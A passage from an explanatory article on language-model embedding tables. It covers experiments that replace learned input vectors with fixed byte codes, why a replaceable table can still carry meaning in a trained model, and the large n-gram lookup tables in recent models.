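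The model with the byte code also has about 3 million more trainable parameters than the baseline, by this count. The byte code removes about 35 million of the roughly 38 million parameters on the input side, but the model adds a separate output matrix of 38 million. A comparison with a baseline that has separate learned input and output matrices would show how much the input code itself contributes.

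Even if the byte code clearly performed better, that wouldn't show that a model can do without learned input vectors. When the code is multiplied by $P$, each 1 in it selects a row of $P$, just as a token's number selects a row of $W_E$. Shravan's input vector is therefore a sum of learned rows, one for each byte at its position. This makes $P$ an embedding table too, with entries for bytes at particular positions instead of whole tokens.

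The choice of input vectors also affected how the trained models behaved. Shravan gave them 110 pairs of prompts that differed by one typing error. The most likely next token stayed the same in 55.5% of pairs with the byte code and 47.3% with the learned table. This difference of nine pairs is only modest evidence that the input layer matters.

Shravan has also released models with up to 120 billion parameters that use the byte code. These models show that training works at that scale, but Shravan notes that they contain other new components and have no matching baselines.

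### Dispensable and unused are different things

Taken together, the two experiments make it likely that small transformers can reach a normal loss without a learned row for every token. This is a claim about what training could achieve with a different input layer. Write $E$ for the input vectors and $\theta$ for all the other weights. The experiments suggest that

$$\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(E_{\text{fixed}}, \theta) \;\approx\; \min_{E,\,\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(E, \theta)$$

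On both sides, the blocks adapt to the vectors they receive. Whether a finished model uses its table is a separate question. It concerns how much the loss changes when the blocks stay as they are and only the table changes from its trained values $E^*$ to some other values $E'$:

$$\mathcal{L}(E', \theta^*) - \mathcal{L}(E^*, \theta^*)$$

This difference can be large even if the first two losses are equal. The invented two-dimensional model stored "river" as (2, 0) and "savings" as (0, 2). Swapping these two rows changes the hidden state of "bank" in "river bank" from (2.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5), so any later computation would treat the bank as a place for money. If the later parts were trained again with the swapped rows, they would learn to treat the second dimension as representing water, and the model would work as well as before.

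In experiments on real models, changing rows of the embedding table without changing the blocks affected the output, as with the edits to "winter". Bochkov's experiments don't contradict this, because they never alter the table of a finished model. They support the claim that meaning can develop in the blocks, but not the stronger claim that the tables of ordinary models hold no meaning. Bochkov's own map of Mistral Nemo's learned rows shows numbers, professions and animals in loose groups.

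The contents of the embedding table can also determine how well the transformer blocks learn a task. For example, a small GPT-2 mastered addition with a pretrained table but not from scratch. Such a difference might barely change the average next-token loss on ordinary text, because so little of that text is addition.

A safer conclusion than Bochkov's would be that, given enough training, transformer blocks can compensate for many kinds of input vectors. This has limited relevance to explaining existing models, because nearly all widely used ones learned their embedding tables and blocks together.

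### Developers are building larger tables

Bochkov and Shravan tried to remove the learned table while several developers were enlarging theirs. LongCat-Flash-Lite and the recent models from the Qwen Team and DeepSeek-AI have tens of billions of parameters or more in lookup tables. Most of these parameters are in rows for short sequences of tokens.

These designs weaken the idea that a lookup is uninteresting because it involves no computation. A row for the sequence "n", "ort", "he", "astern" could supply a vector for "northeastern" directly, whereas an ordinary model assembles one over several blocks. That work would happen during training instead, and the table would store the result. Researchers who study only the blocks of such a model could think that detokenization is missing.

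They also count against the view that tables contribute little. Developers would have little reason to store so many parameters in tables that didn't improve their models. Liu and colleagues also found that, up to a point, adding parameters to the tables improved models more than adding them to the transformer blocks.

However, this evidence is about a different kind of table from the one Bochkov froze. A table with one row per token can only hold information about single tokens, and a model may be able to recover most of that from spelling or from the first MLP. There are far more sequences of tokens, and many are names and fixed phrases whose meaning can't be worked out from the parts. It is therefore quite possible that a model needs the sequence tables but not the single-token table. The Qwen Team's tables also feed into the second layer, so they aren't part of the input layer in the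 narrow sense.

As with single-token rows, researchers can examine these rows without choosing sample texts, but hashing makes them harder to interpret. If a chemical name and part of a song title shared a row, the row would be a compromise between them, and its neighbours could suggest a connection that exists only because of the hash function.
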